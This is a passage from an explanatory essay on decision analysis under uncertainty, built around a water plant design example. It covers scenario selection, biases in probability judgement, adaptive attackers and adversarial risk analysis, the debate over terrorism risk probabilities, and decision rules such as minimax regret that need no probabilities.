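Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, varied the number of scenarios in a simulation. The task was to place 20 military assets, such as aircraft and fuel depots, at five Indo-Pacific bases before a conflict. Each base could hold five assets. A simple method filled the most valuable bases first, regardless of threat. The alternative multiplied each base's value by one minus its threat level, averaged the results over the scenarios, and filled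 the bases with the highest averages first.

They compared the plans by "posture efficiency". This is the assets' readiness (from 0 to 1) multiplied by the share of bases occupied and divided by the logarithm of the upkeep cost plus 2. The table shows how much more efficient the scenario-based plan was than the simple one.

| Pattern of threat | 5 scenarios | 20 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
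| Similar at every base | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Greater at more valuable bases | 19.8% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| Usually concentrated on one random base | 10.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |

Norris and colleagues conclude that planners need only 5 to 20 well-chosen scenarios, and that beyond 20 the gain changes by less than one percentage point. For the second pattern, the change is that small only in the raw efficiency figures, where the gain fell from 0.021 to 0.014. As a percentage of the simple plan's efficiency, the gain fell from 15.3 to 9.9.

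A larger gain with five scenarios also doesn't mean that five scenarios produce a better plan, because the researchers appear to have scored each plan on the same scenarios they used to build it. This favours plans that fit chance features of a small sample. In the second pattern, the difference between the most and least valuable bases, after allowing for threat, is only about 0.05 on average. With five random scenarios, chance alone will typically shift a base's average by about that much, so the optimiser may have picked whichever bases happened to look safe in those five. The researchers also used one fixed set of scenarios for each condition, so their ten repetitions varied the assets' starting state but not the threats.

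A fairer test would be to build plans from 5, 20 and 100 scenarios and score them all on a fresh set. Norris and colleagues used fresh scenarios in later experiments, but they built those plans from 20 scenarios each, so the results don't show how many scenarios are needed.

A later experiment suggests why the answer may not carry over to other problems. A single scenario with the average threat at each base led to exactly the same results as 20 separate scenarios, because the placement method uses only averages. Extra scenarios helped only by making those averages more accurate. Averages would not be enough for a water plant whose backup pumps fail only when a flood and a power cut happen together, since a scenario with an average flood and an average power cut might not show any failure.

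The study better supports the more modest claim that the choice of scenarios matters more when threats are concentrated. The researchers scored the simple plan with five sets of scenarios and ten starting states. The choice of set accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in the results when threats were similar at every base, and about 17 per cent when the more valuable bases faced greater threats.

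### How the list changes the probabilities

Splitting a flood scenario into several does no harm if their probabilities still add up to the original probability. But people who estimate probabilities from the longer list may arrive at a different total.

Decisions and Designs reports an early sign of this from research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. People judged a source of failure to be more important when researchers presented its branch as two separate branches. Adding detail within the branches had little effect.

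Craig Fox and Robert Clemen call the effect partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). In five studies, they found that people's probability estimates lean towards an equal share for each category on the list. They suggest that people start with equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis also showed it.

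A small bias of this kind can change which design wins. Suppose the water company's staff believe the probabilities of a flood, a break-in and a cyberattack are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but each answer they give is 70 per cent their own belief and 30 per cent an equal share. With three scenarios on the list, they answer 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24. Design 3 still beats Design 2, by 66.1 to 64.6.

The analysts now split the cyberattack scenario into two, one for outside hackers and one for a dishonest employee. Each scenario's equal share falls from a third to a quarter, but cyberattacks now receive two shares, or half the total. Their combined probability becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29, while the probability of a flood falls to 0.425 and that of a break-in to 0.285. Design 2 now scores higher, 65.9 to 65.7, although nobody has learned anything new about the threats.

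Analysts can reduce the effect by asking for the probability of any cyberattack before asking how that probability is split among specific cyberattacks. They can also check for the effect by giving two groups of staff different lists. If the groups' total probabilities for cyberattacks differ a lot, the list is probably influencing the answers.

Threats missing from the list cause a related problem. In the fault-tree research, people hardly noticed what the researchers had left out, and experienced mechanics did no better. The formula for overall expected utility requires a complete list, but Fischer and colleagues remark that exhaustiveness is "often obtained by fiat", meaning that analysts just declare the list complete. Adding an "anything else" scenario makes the gap visible. It is hard to score, because nobody knows what it contains, but evaluators can work out how badly the leading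 design would have to do in it to lose its overall lead.

### Other errors in judging probability

People often judge an event to be likely if they can easily imagine or remember examples of it. Decisions and Designs describes a study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and Fischhoff in which people overestimated deaths from causes that the press covers heavily, such as floods, tornadoes and fires, and underestimated deaths from less publicised causes. The amount of coverage predicted the errors moderately well. Warning people about the bias did not make their answers more accurate, so a water company shouldn't expect a short briefing to correct its managers' estimates after a widely reported cyberattack.

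Records of how often something has happened are a better starting point, but people often neglect them once they have information about the particular case. Bar-Hillel found that people neglect the background rate because it seems irrelevant, and that they are more willing to use it if they can see it as a cause. Managers may therefore give a flood record more weight if a hydrologist also explains why the river floods.

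In other experiments, people reacted too weakly to new evidence. Fischer and colleagues describe one from 1966 by Phillips and Edwards, who filled one bag with 60 red and 40 blue poker chips and another with 40 red and 60 blue. They chose a bag at random and drew chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the chosen bag is the mostly red one by 1.5, and each blue chip divides them by 1.5. After eight red and four blue chips, the odds are 1.5^4, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84. In experiments like this one, people usually changed their estimates in the right direction but by too little.

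People sometimes give specific evidence too much weight and sometimes too little, so evaluators can't correct their estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction. Fischer and colleagues favour having experts judge how much more likely each piece of evidence would be under one hypothesis than another, and having a computer combine those judgements using Bayes' theorem, the rule used in the calculation with the chips.

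### Break-even probabilities

Evaluators can also turn the problem round and ask how far a probability would have to move before another design became the best. Let f be the probability of a flood at the water plant, and keep the other two probabilities in their original ratio of 3 to 2. A break-in then has a probability of 0.6 × (1 − f) and a cyberattack 0.4 × (1 − f). If there is no flood, Design 1 scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 25 = 34 on average. The same calculation gives 76 for Design 2 and 63 for Design 3. The overall expected utilities are therefore

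- Design 1: 90f + 34(1 − f) = 34 + 56f
- Design 2: 50f + 76(1 − f) = 76 − 26f
- Design 3: 70f + 63(1 − f) = 63 + 7f

Designs 2 and 3 have equal expected utility when 76 − 26f = 63 + 7f, so f = 13/33, or about 0.39. Designs 1 and 3 have equal expected utility when 34 + 56f = 63 + 7f, so f = 29/49, or about 0.59. Design 2 is best when f is below about 0.39, Design 3 is best between about 0.39 and 0.59, and Design 1 is best above about 0.59.

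| Probability of a flood | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50.8 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
| 0.4 | 56.4 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| 0.5 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.2 |
| 0.7 | 73.2 | 57.8 | 67.9 |

People can often agree that the probability lies in this range more easily than they can agree on a number. One hydrologist may put the probability of a flood at 0.42 and another at 0.55, but both estimates lie between 0.39 and 0.59, so both support Design 3. Choosing the wrong design also makes little difference when the true probability is close to a break-even point. If it is 0.6, the company loses only 0.4 points by building Design 3 instead of Design 1.

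If one hydrologist says 0.3 and the other says 0.5, the range shows that their disagreement affects the decision and may be worth paying to investigate, but it doesn't settle the matter. Analysts should collect the estimates before they announce the range, because a manager who already favours Design 1 could otherwise choose an estimate just above 0.59.

The range from 0.39 to 0.59 assumes that a break-in stays one and a half times as likely as a cyberattack. To drop that assumption, let b and c be the probabilities of a break-in and a cyberattack, so that a flood has a probability of 1 − b − c. Design 3's lead over Design 2 is

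20(1 − b − c) − 5b − 25c = 20 − 25b − 45c

This is positive when 5b + 9c is less than 4. Similarly, Design 3 beats Design 1 when 9b + 11c is more than 4. For instance, if the probability of a flood is 0.5, Design 3 is the best as long as the probability of a cyberattack is below 0.375. If several experts' estimates all meet both conditions, any average of them does too, so the experts can choose Design 3 without first agreeing on a compromise.

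Testing many probabilities at once can make results look more robust than they are if the errors are independent, because independent errors largely cancel out. Norris and colleagues multiplied the weight of each of 20 scenarios by a separate random number between 0.7 and 1.3, and at least 90 per cent of the assets stayed where they were. But a planner who overestimates the threat from drones will probably give too much weight to every scenario that involves them, so a fair test would raise all of those weights together.

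Break-even probabilities also depend on the scores. If Design 3 scored 68 in a flood instead of 70, it would be the best only at flood probabilities between about 0.42 and 0.57. If it scored less than about 62.4, it would not be the best at any flood probability, with the probabilities of the other two scenarios kept in a ratio of 3 to 2. An 8-point error in one score could therefore affect the choice of design more than the hydrologists' entire disagreement.

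## What changes when attackers respond to the design?

Intruders who find a plant's fences too hard to climb may attack its control software instead. An adaptive attacker takes the design into account when choosing how to attack. *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) cites several game-theoretic studies in which rational attackers turn to softer targets as defenders invest in security. When attackers adapt, the scenario probabilities differ from one design to another, so a calculation that uses the same probabilities for every design may choose the wrong design.

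### Probabilities that depend on the design

In the formula for overall expected utility, p(s) becomes p(s|d), the probability of scenario s if the company builds design d:

EU(d) = Σ p(s|d) × EU(d|s)

Suppose the water plant faces a flood with probability 0.37 and an attack with the remaining 0.63, whichever design the company builds. If the shares of attacks are also fixed, at 60 per cent break-ins (0.378) and 40 per cent cyberattacks (0.252), Design 2 narrowly beats Design 3. If the attackers instead always pick the attack that hurts the plant most, they would break in against Design 2, which scores 70 in a break-in and 85 in a cyberattack. They would launch a cyberattack against Designs 1 and 3.

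| | Most harmful attack | Overall, fixed shares | Overall, most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | Cyberattack (25) | 54.72 | 49.05 |
| Design 2 | Break-in (70) | 66.38 | 62.60 |
| Design 3 | Cyberattack (60) | 65.59 | 63.70 |

Design 3 now leads because its protection against the two attacks is more even. When someone attacks, it averages 63 with fixed shares, and attackers who choose between the two attacks can lower this only to 60. They can lower Design 2's average from 76 to 70.

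The attackers' choice matters only when the designs are close in expected utility. If attackers choose the most harmful attack, the range of flood probabilities at which Design 3 is best widens from 0.39–0.59 to about 0.33–0.64. At the original flood probability of 0.5, the company should build Design 3 in either case.

Design 3 overtakes Design 2 once about 42 per cent of attackers adapt by choosing the most harmful attack and the rest keep to the fixed shares.

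Analysts can model an enemy without letting it respond to the design. In the simulation by Norris and colleagues, for example, the threats stayed the same wherever the planners put their aircraft and fuel.

### What the attacker sees, can do and wants

The calculation assumes that attackers can see the design. This is plausible for a fence but less so for control software, which outsiders may know little about. The calculation also assumes that attackers can mount either attack, although a thief with bolt cutters may know nothing about computers. If attackers specialise, few of them will switch, and treating the share of each attack as fixed may be nearly right.

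The remaining assumption is that the attackers gain a point for every point the company loses, which game theorists call a zero-sum game. John and Rosoff (2014), in *Validation of Proxy Random Utility Models for Adaptive Adversaries*, argue that defenders are hardly ever justified in assuming this. Criminals may want money, for example, and protesters may want publicity.

A protective measure can do harm when an attacker has different aims. Suppose the company could add a taller fence to Design 3, which would raise its break-in score from 65 to 75 and leave its other scores unchanged. Suppose also that the attackers only want money, and that breaking in to steal equipment pays better than a cyberattack unless the taller fence is there.

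| How attackers choose | Design 3 | Design 3 with taller fence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 65.59 | 69.37 | +3.78 |
| Most harmful attack | 63.70 | 63.70 | 0 |
| Most profitable attack | 66.85 | 63.70 | −3.15 |

Attackers who wanted to do the most harm would have attacked the software anyway, so the fence makes no difference to what they do. The fence leads those who want money to switch from an attack that leaves the plant with a score of 65 to one that leaves it with 60, so the company would be better off without the fence, even if it were free.

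The version with the taller fence dominates the original but has lower overall expected utility if attackers want money. Discarding dominated designs is still safe if attackers always choose the most harmful attack, because raising some of a design's scores can't reduce its lowest score. Evaluators who are unsure what attackers want should consider how attackers would respond to each design before discarding the dominated ones.

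A design may also deter some attackers. The company then needs a "no incident" scenario so that the probabilities still add up to one. Suppose this scenario scores 100 under every design, and that Design 2 deters a tenth of attackers while Design 3 deters none. If the rest choose the most harmful attack, Design 2 gains 0.063 × (100 − 70) = 1.89 points and leads again, by 64.49 to 63.70.

### Paté-Cornell and Guikema's model

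Analysts need a way to estimate p(s|d). Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) proposed one for the US government in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They stress that their numbers are fictitious and that the value of the work lies in its framework, which has five steps.

1. For each group that might attack, analysts estimate how attractive each type of attack would be to it. They multiply the chance of success, as they think the group sees it, by the utility of success to the group. In the simplest version, this utility is the sum of ratings for symbolism, destruction and political disruption.
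2. They turn these figures into probabilities. If a group attacks, the probability that it chooses a certain type of attack is that type's attractiveness divided by the total for all types.
3. They multiply this by the probability that the group will attack at all in the period, and by their own estimate of the chance of success. Adding the results for all groups gives the expected number of successful attacks of each type.
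4. They multiply that number by the harm a successful attack would do to the United States.
5. They repeat the calculation for each protective measure and look for the one that reduces expected harm the most, after allowing for its cost.

The model keeps the attacker's beliefs and values separate from the defender's, so it does not need the zero-sum assumption. A measure can also reduce expected harm by making an attack look less likely to succeed. McGill and colleagues point out that this makes the other attacks relatively more attractive, which is how the model allows for attackers who switch to them.

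In the first example, conventional attacks are the most probable, but a nuclear explosion has the greatest expected harm. The nuclear result depends heavily on the two sides' different estimates of the group's chance of success with a nuclear weapon. The group puts it at 0.01, while the American analysts put it at 0.5. If the analysts also used 0.01, the expected harm would fall from 20 units to 0.4, and the nuclear threat would drop from first to third of the four threats.

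A larger example compares four protective measures. Guarding government buildings ranks first, with a benefit of 22,282 units, and guarding symbolic buildings is practically tied with it at 22,265. In this example, protecting one kind of target does not change the chance of a successful attack on the others, so the figures don't reflect attackers switching targets. Paté-Cornell and Guikema also describe a repeated game in which each side observes the other and revises its beliefs, but do not calculate one.

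The rule in the second step is questionable because a group that knew what it wanted would choose the most attractive attack every time, rather than spread its attacks in proportion to their attractiveness. Paté-Cornell and Guikema agree that analysts should model a group this way if they know its utilities for certain, and say that their own rule partly reflects the analysts' uncertainty.

However, the rule's predictions depend on where the utility scale has its zero. Suppose attackers at the water plant gain one point for each point the plant falls below 100. Against Design 2, a break-in is worth 30 to them and a cyberattack 15, so the rule predicts that 67 per cent will break in. Now suppose that any attempt, successful or not, also earns them 100 points for publicity. The values become 130 and 115, and the predicted share falls to 53 per cent, even though the attackers still prefer a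 break-in by 15 points.

The prediction also depends on how analysts list the attacks. Against Design 3, a cyberattack is worth 40 points and a break-in 35, so the predicted share of cyberattacks is 53 per cent. If analysts list cyberattacks by outside hackers and by dishonest employees separately, at 40 points each, the share rises to 70 per cent.

McGill and colleagues raise a different objection, that analysts using the model start from scenarios suggested by intelligence reports and so may miss an attack nobody has reported. They propose that analysts instead start from the site and list every combination of a vital part and a type of threat that could damage it, then ask how attractive each combination would be to an attacker.

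### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) sets out a more general framework for decisions that involve intelligent opponents, with applications in counterterrorism and business competition. An analyst supports only one side, here the defender. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) explains that the analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's utilities, capabilities and beliefs, and to how he reasons, then solves the problem from his point of view. Because she is unsure of his aims, she gets a probability for each action he might take instead of a single prediction.

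For a design the attacker can see, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a design d.
2. Draw one possible set of aims and beliefs for the attacker from the defender's probabilities.
3. Find the attack with the highest expected utility for an attacker with those aims and beliefs.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the probability of that attack if the company builds d.
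5. Use these probabilities to calculate the design's overall expected utility, then do the same for the other designs.

The water plant example is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose again that attackers gain a point for each point the plant loses, but that a cyberattack is also worth an extra b points to them. b may be positive, because a hacker abroad is hard to arrest, or negative, because hacking takes skill and time. The company considers every value of b from −20 to 30 equally likely.

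Against Design 2, a break-in is worth 30 points and a cyberattack 15 + b, so the attackers choose a cyberattack if b is more than 15. The chance of this is 15/50 = 0.3. Against Design 3, the values are 35 and 40 + b, so they choose a cyberattack if b is more than −5, which has a probability of 35/50 = 0.7. For Design 1 the probability is 0.9. Design 2's overall expected utility is therefore

0.37 × 50 + 0.63 × (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 85) = 65.4

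| How the company expects attackers to choose | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 54.7 | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| In proportion to the harm (Paté-Cornell and Guikema's rule) | 53.3 | 65.8 | 65.2 |
| Best attack for them, aims uncertain | 50.0 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Most harmful attack | 49.1 | 62.6 | 63.7 |

Design 2 scores highest again, even though every attacker now responds to the design, because many who face it would choose a cyberattack for other reasons when a different attack would do more harm. But if the company thought b was equally likely to be anywhere from −25 to 25, Design 3 would score higher, by 65.0 to 64.5. Since the ranking depends on what attackers want, the company has to investigate that as seriously as it investigates how often the river floods.

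### How this differs from an equilibrium analysis

Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium is easy to find if the attackers can see the design and everyone knows that they want to do the most harm. The attackers choose the most harmful attack on each design, so the company builds Design 3 and expects 63.7.

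It is harder to find if the company can keep its choice secret. Design 1 does worse than Design 3 against either attack, so only two designs matter:

| | All attackers break in | All attackers choose a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Design 2 | 62.60 | 72.05 |
| Design 3 | 66.85 | 63.70 |

If the attackers expect Design 2, they will break in. But if the company expects a break-in, it will build Design 3. The attackers should then choose a cyberattack, and the company should return to Design 2. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The company builds Design 2 with probability 0.25 and Design 3 with probability 0.75, while the attackers break in with probability of about 0.66. The company's expected utility is then 65.8 whatever the attackers do, so keeping its choice secret gains it about two points.

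In an adversarial risk analysis, the company would instead estimate the probability that attackers will break in, and build Design 2 if it was below 0.66 and Design 3 if it was above. That estimate depends on what the attackers think the company will build, which depends on what they think it expects them to do, and so on. Analysts have to stop this chain of reasoning at some point, for example by assuming that attackers think only one or two steps ahead. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for opponents who reason in different ways, including some who behave randomly.

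In slides on *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) object that equilibrium analysis makes strict and unrealistic assumptions. Its basic form assumes that each side knows the other's aims, and knows that the other knows its own. Versions that allow for ignorance usually assume that both sides started from the same probabilities, but a water company and a criminal gang have never discussed theirs. Rios et al. also ask what an analyst should do when there are several equilibria. The choice matters little in a zero-sum game, where every equilibrium gives the same expected result, but when the two sides' interests are not directly opposed, the equilibria may recommend different designs.

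An equilibrium protects the company against an attacker who can predict its reasoning. Suppose the company estimates the probability of a break-in at 0.5 and builds Design 2, expecting a utility of 67.3. If the attackers guess this, they will all break in, and the company's expected utility will be only 62.6. Choosing a design at random in the equilibrium proportions would have guaranteed it an expected utility of 65.8. But that guarantee depends on the scores being zero-sum, and few boards would be willing to choose a water plant's design at random.

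### Can outsiders work out what attackers want?

Both adversarial risk analysis and Paté-Cornell and Guikema's model rely on experts to describe the aims of people who won't discuss them. John and Rosoff tested whether this is possible by studying two animal rights groups that used civil disobedience. For each group, a research assistant built a model of its aims from its publications and websites, without speaking to anyone in the group. John and Rosoff then compared the model with the answers of someone from the group.

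In the first test, the assistant and an employee of the group each built a complete model. The two models shared four types of campaign, and the correlation between their expected utilities for these was 0.81. In the second test, the group's representative used the assistant's list of campaigns, objectives and scores, and supplied only his own weights and attitudes to risk. The correlation across seven campaigns was 0.58, and the same campaign ranked first in both models.

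These results are mildly encouraging at best. Four campaigns are too few for a reliable correlation, and some of the agreement in the second test arose because both sides used the same scores. John and Rosoff acknowledge that one person can't represent a whole group. Groups that plan violence may also publish less about their aims, or be more misleading about them.

In both tests, the group's representative put much more weight on media attention than the assistant did (41 per cent against 18 in the first test). John and Rosoff suspect that political groups want coverage more than they admit in print. If they are right, analysts who rely on published statements will tend to underestimate the probability of attacks that attract attention.

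### The dispute over probabilities for terrorist attacks

Some critics think experts should not be asked for the probability of a terrorist's decision at all. The argument became public after the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The assessment used computer models to rank 28 disease agents by risk. In an approach engineers call probabilistic risk assessment, experts supplied a probability for each step towards an attack, including the terrorists' own choices, much as engineers estimate the chance that a valve will fail.

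The department asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. Its report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), describes mathematical mistakes that had corrupted the results, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems in how the department had represented terrorists' behaviour. Five members of the review committee summarise its case in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They say that terrorists choose whatever best achieves their aims within the limits they perceive, and do not assign probabilities to their own choices.

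Parnell and colleagues add that the method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to the target and the means of attack, and multiplying them would have produced a tiny risk. This argument is weaker, because multiplying goes wrong only if analysts mistake the risk of one narrow scenario for the risk of the whole class.

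The committee proposed three alternatives. The first was a decision model that treats both sides' actions as choices and everything else as chance. The second was a three-stage model in which the defender invests openly, the attacker responds, and the defender reacts with whatever the investment has provided. The third was a game-theoretic model with uncertain consequences. According to Parnell and colleagues, all three calculate the attacker's best actions, so analysts don't need to supply probabilities for them. But analysts still have to specify the attacker's aims and abilities, which may be just as uncertain.

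The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations", which left it free to reject others. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic risk assessment more fully in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They accept that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, may adapt to defences, and they discuss game theory as a useful addition. But they hold that every probability depends on what the person judging it knows, whether it concerns terrorism, natural hazards or machinery. On this view, even if an attacker knows exactly what he will do, the defender doesn't, and a probability is the natural way for her to express her uncertainty.

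Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reply that an estimate can change what it is meant to predict. If attackers learn how the defender ranks five possible attacks and always choose the third, the attacks she ranks as most likely will never happen. If they choose the attack she considers most likely to succeed, even a random ranking will come true.

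Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because attackers may still learn something the defender doesn't know. In an example from Brown and Cox, both sides initially believe that Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and Plan B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan and prevent 900,000 of these deaths if the attacker uses it, or divide the defences and prevent 800,000 whichever plan is used. If the attacker learns nothing more, he will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. This saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 if the defences are divided.

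But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. If it will, which has a probability of 0.6, he chooses B and succeeds. Otherwise he tries A, which has a 0.3 probability of success. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but dividing the defences now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. The probability that he attempts A has risen from 0 to 0.4, although the defender has learned nothing new about either plan.

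If the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A when both would work, he attempts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.42. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest in this case, because there is a 0.28 chance that he won't attack. This is wrong if risk means expected deaths. Every attempt he makes now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.72, compared with 0.6 when he could investigate neither plan.

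Past attacks may be misleading too. Brown and Cox invent a record in which Plan A succeeded four times as often as Plan B, which suggests that the defender should strengthen her protection against A:

| Attacks that succeeded | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

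Plan A succeeded more often overall only because skilled attackers nearly always used it. Both skilled and less skilled attackers succeeded about twice as often with Plan B. If stronger defences against Plan A drove all attackers to Plan B, and these rates held, more attacks would succeed than before.

Brown and Cox calculate several attack probabilities, so these examples don't prove that a defender can't have one. The examples show that the probability depends on what the attacker may discover and how he will use it, which an expert who gives a single figure may overlook. An adversarial risk analysis can account for this by treating what the attacker will learn as one more thing the defender is unsure about. Brown and Cox consider such modelling possible and important. But they doubt that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can investigate should settle on one set of probabilities,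 and they recommend a choice that performs reasonably well across all the sets that fit what she knows.

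## What if nobody can agree on the probabilities?

Several rules older than Brown and Cox's don't use probabilities. They suit deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation in which experts or stakeholders don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable different conditions are, or how to value the results. The water company would face it if its hydrologists' estimates of the probability of a flood ran from 0.2 to 0.8 and no research could narrow that range in time.

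### Four rules that need no probabilities

Under the worst-case rule, evaluators choose the design whose lowest score is highest. Under the best-case rule, they choose the design with the highest score in any scenario. Under the equal-probability rule, they take the plain average of each design's scores and choose the design with the highest average.

Savage suggested the minimax-regret rule in 1954. A design's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any design gets in that scenario. Evaluators find each design's largest regret across the scenarios and choose the design whose largest regret is smallest.

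| Regret | Flood | Break-in | Cyberattack | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Design 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Design 3 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

For the water plant, the four rules lead to three different choices:

| Rule | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (lowest score) | 25 | 50 | 60 | Design 3 |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 60 | 40 | 25 | Design 3 |
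| Best case (highest score) | 90 | 85 | 70 | Design 1 |
| Equal probabilities (average) | 51.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 | Design 2 |

A company that followed the worst-case or minimax-regret rule would build Design 3 whatever it learned about the probabilities. If everyone agreed that the probability of a flood was 0.7, Design 1 would have the highest overall expected utility, at 73.2 against 67.9 for Design 3, but the company would still build Design 3. It would do so even if the probability were 0.99, when Design 1 would lead by almost 20 points.

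### The worst-case rule

Design 3 guarantees the company an expected utility of at least 60 in every scenario, no matter how likely anyone thinks each scenario is. The rule is also correct against adaptive attackers who always choose the most harmful attack. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) reports that Abraham Wald, the statistician who developed the rule, thought it reasonable in general when the probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them.

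Floods, however, aren't aimed at the places where they would do the most damage, and comparing designs by their lowest scores can let a very improbable scenario decide the choice. Suppose the analysts add a burst dam upstream, with a probability of one in 10,000, in which Designs 1, 2 and 3 score 30, 20 and 10. The lowest scores are now 25, 20 and 10, so by this rule the company should switch to Design 1. In the expected-utility calculation, the burst dam changes Design 3's lead over Design 1 by less than 0.003 points. Evaluators could leave out scenarios that are too improbable to matter, but they would then still be judging probabilities.

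The rule also ignores all of a design's scores except the lowest. A design that scored 61 in every scenario would beat one that scored 60 in a cyberattack and 100 in the other two.

### Minimax regret

A scenario that is equally disastrous under every design can give them all the same lowest score, and the worst-case rule then can't choose between them. Regret in that scenario is zero for every design, so evaluators who use minimax regret can focus on the scenarios where their choice matters. The burst dam doesn't change their choice either, since Design 3's regret there is only 20. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend minimax regret for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions later.

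An improbable scenario can still decide the choice if the designs differ enough in it. A design nobody would build can also affect the ranking of the others, which is a more distinctive problem. Suppose the company can choose only between Designs 2 and 3. Design 2 falls 20 points short of Design 3 in a flood, while Design 3 falls short of Design 2 by 5 points in a break-in and 25 in a cyberattack. The largest regret is 20 for Design 2 and 25 for Design 3, so the company chooses Design 2.

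A contractor then submits Design 1. The best available score in a flood rises from 70 to 90, which doubles Design 2's largest regret to 40. Design 3's largest regret stays at 25, so the company now chooses Design 3. Design 1 has the largest regret of all, and it would have the same effect even if it scored zero in a break-in or a cyberattack. Design 3's contractor could help its own bid by entering a second bid that offers only an excellent flood wall.

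Someone who wants to avoid blame might accept this result, because after a flood, critics of Design 2 could call Design 1 a missed opportunity only if the company had been offered it. But if the aim is to protect the water supply, the rejected bid doesn't affect how well Designs 2 and 3 would do that.

### Best cases and equal probabilities

The best-case rule can suit people who have little to lose and a lot to gain. TU Delft's examples are people who work with intellectual property or social networks. An investor who puts small sums into many inventions may care mainly about how large a success each could be. A water company is in the opposite position, because its customers suffer a lot in a bad year and gain little from an unusually good one.

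*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces a compromise between the best and worst cases to notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. Evaluators choose a coefficient of optimism, α, between 0 and 1, and give each design the figure

α × highest score + (1 − α) × lowest score

This is 25 + 65α for Design 1, 50 + 35α for Design 2 and 60 + 10α for Design 3. The company should choose Design 3 if α is below 0.4, Design 2 if it is between 0.4 and about 0.83, and Design 1 if it is higher. Directors can't use flood records to settle a disagreement about α, because α describes their own attitude.

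Assigning equal probabilities at least takes every score into account. If the company has no reason to think one scenario more likely than another, any other weighting looks arbitrary. But, as before, splitting one flood scenario into several can change which design is chosen. Maskin (1979) notes that there are many ways to describe nature, so many different lists of states could apply to the same world. Ignorance about the threats gives the company no reason to prefer one list to another.

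### Conditions that the rules break

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied rules of this kind through the axioms they satisfy. Most people would find these three conditions reasonable:

- Splitting: if the analysts divide a scenario into two, and every design scores the same in both as it did before, the choice stays the same.
- Rejected designs: adding a design that the company won't choose does not alter its choice among the others.
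- Equal changes: if every design's score in one scenario rises or falls by the same amount, the choice stays the same.

| Rule | Splitting | Rejected designs | Equal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Minimax regret | Meets | Breaks | Meets |
| Best case | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Equal probabilities | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| Expected utility | Meets | Meets | Meets |

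The worst-case rule breaks the last condition. If a flood turns out to be 50 points worse under every design, the flood scores fall to 40, 0 and 20, and the designs' lowest scores become 25, 0 and 20. Under the rule, the company should now choose Design 1, even though the differences between the designs' scores are the same as before in every scenario.

Expected utility meets all three conditions, as long as the probabilities of the parts of a split scenario add up to its original probability. This is a strong argument for using probabilities, but it doesn't determine which ones to use when people disagree.

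### Choosing with a set of probabilities

Evaluators who can't settle on one set of probabilities may still be able to rule some out. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is to calculate each design's overall expected utility under every set that remains, then choose the design whose lowest result is highest.

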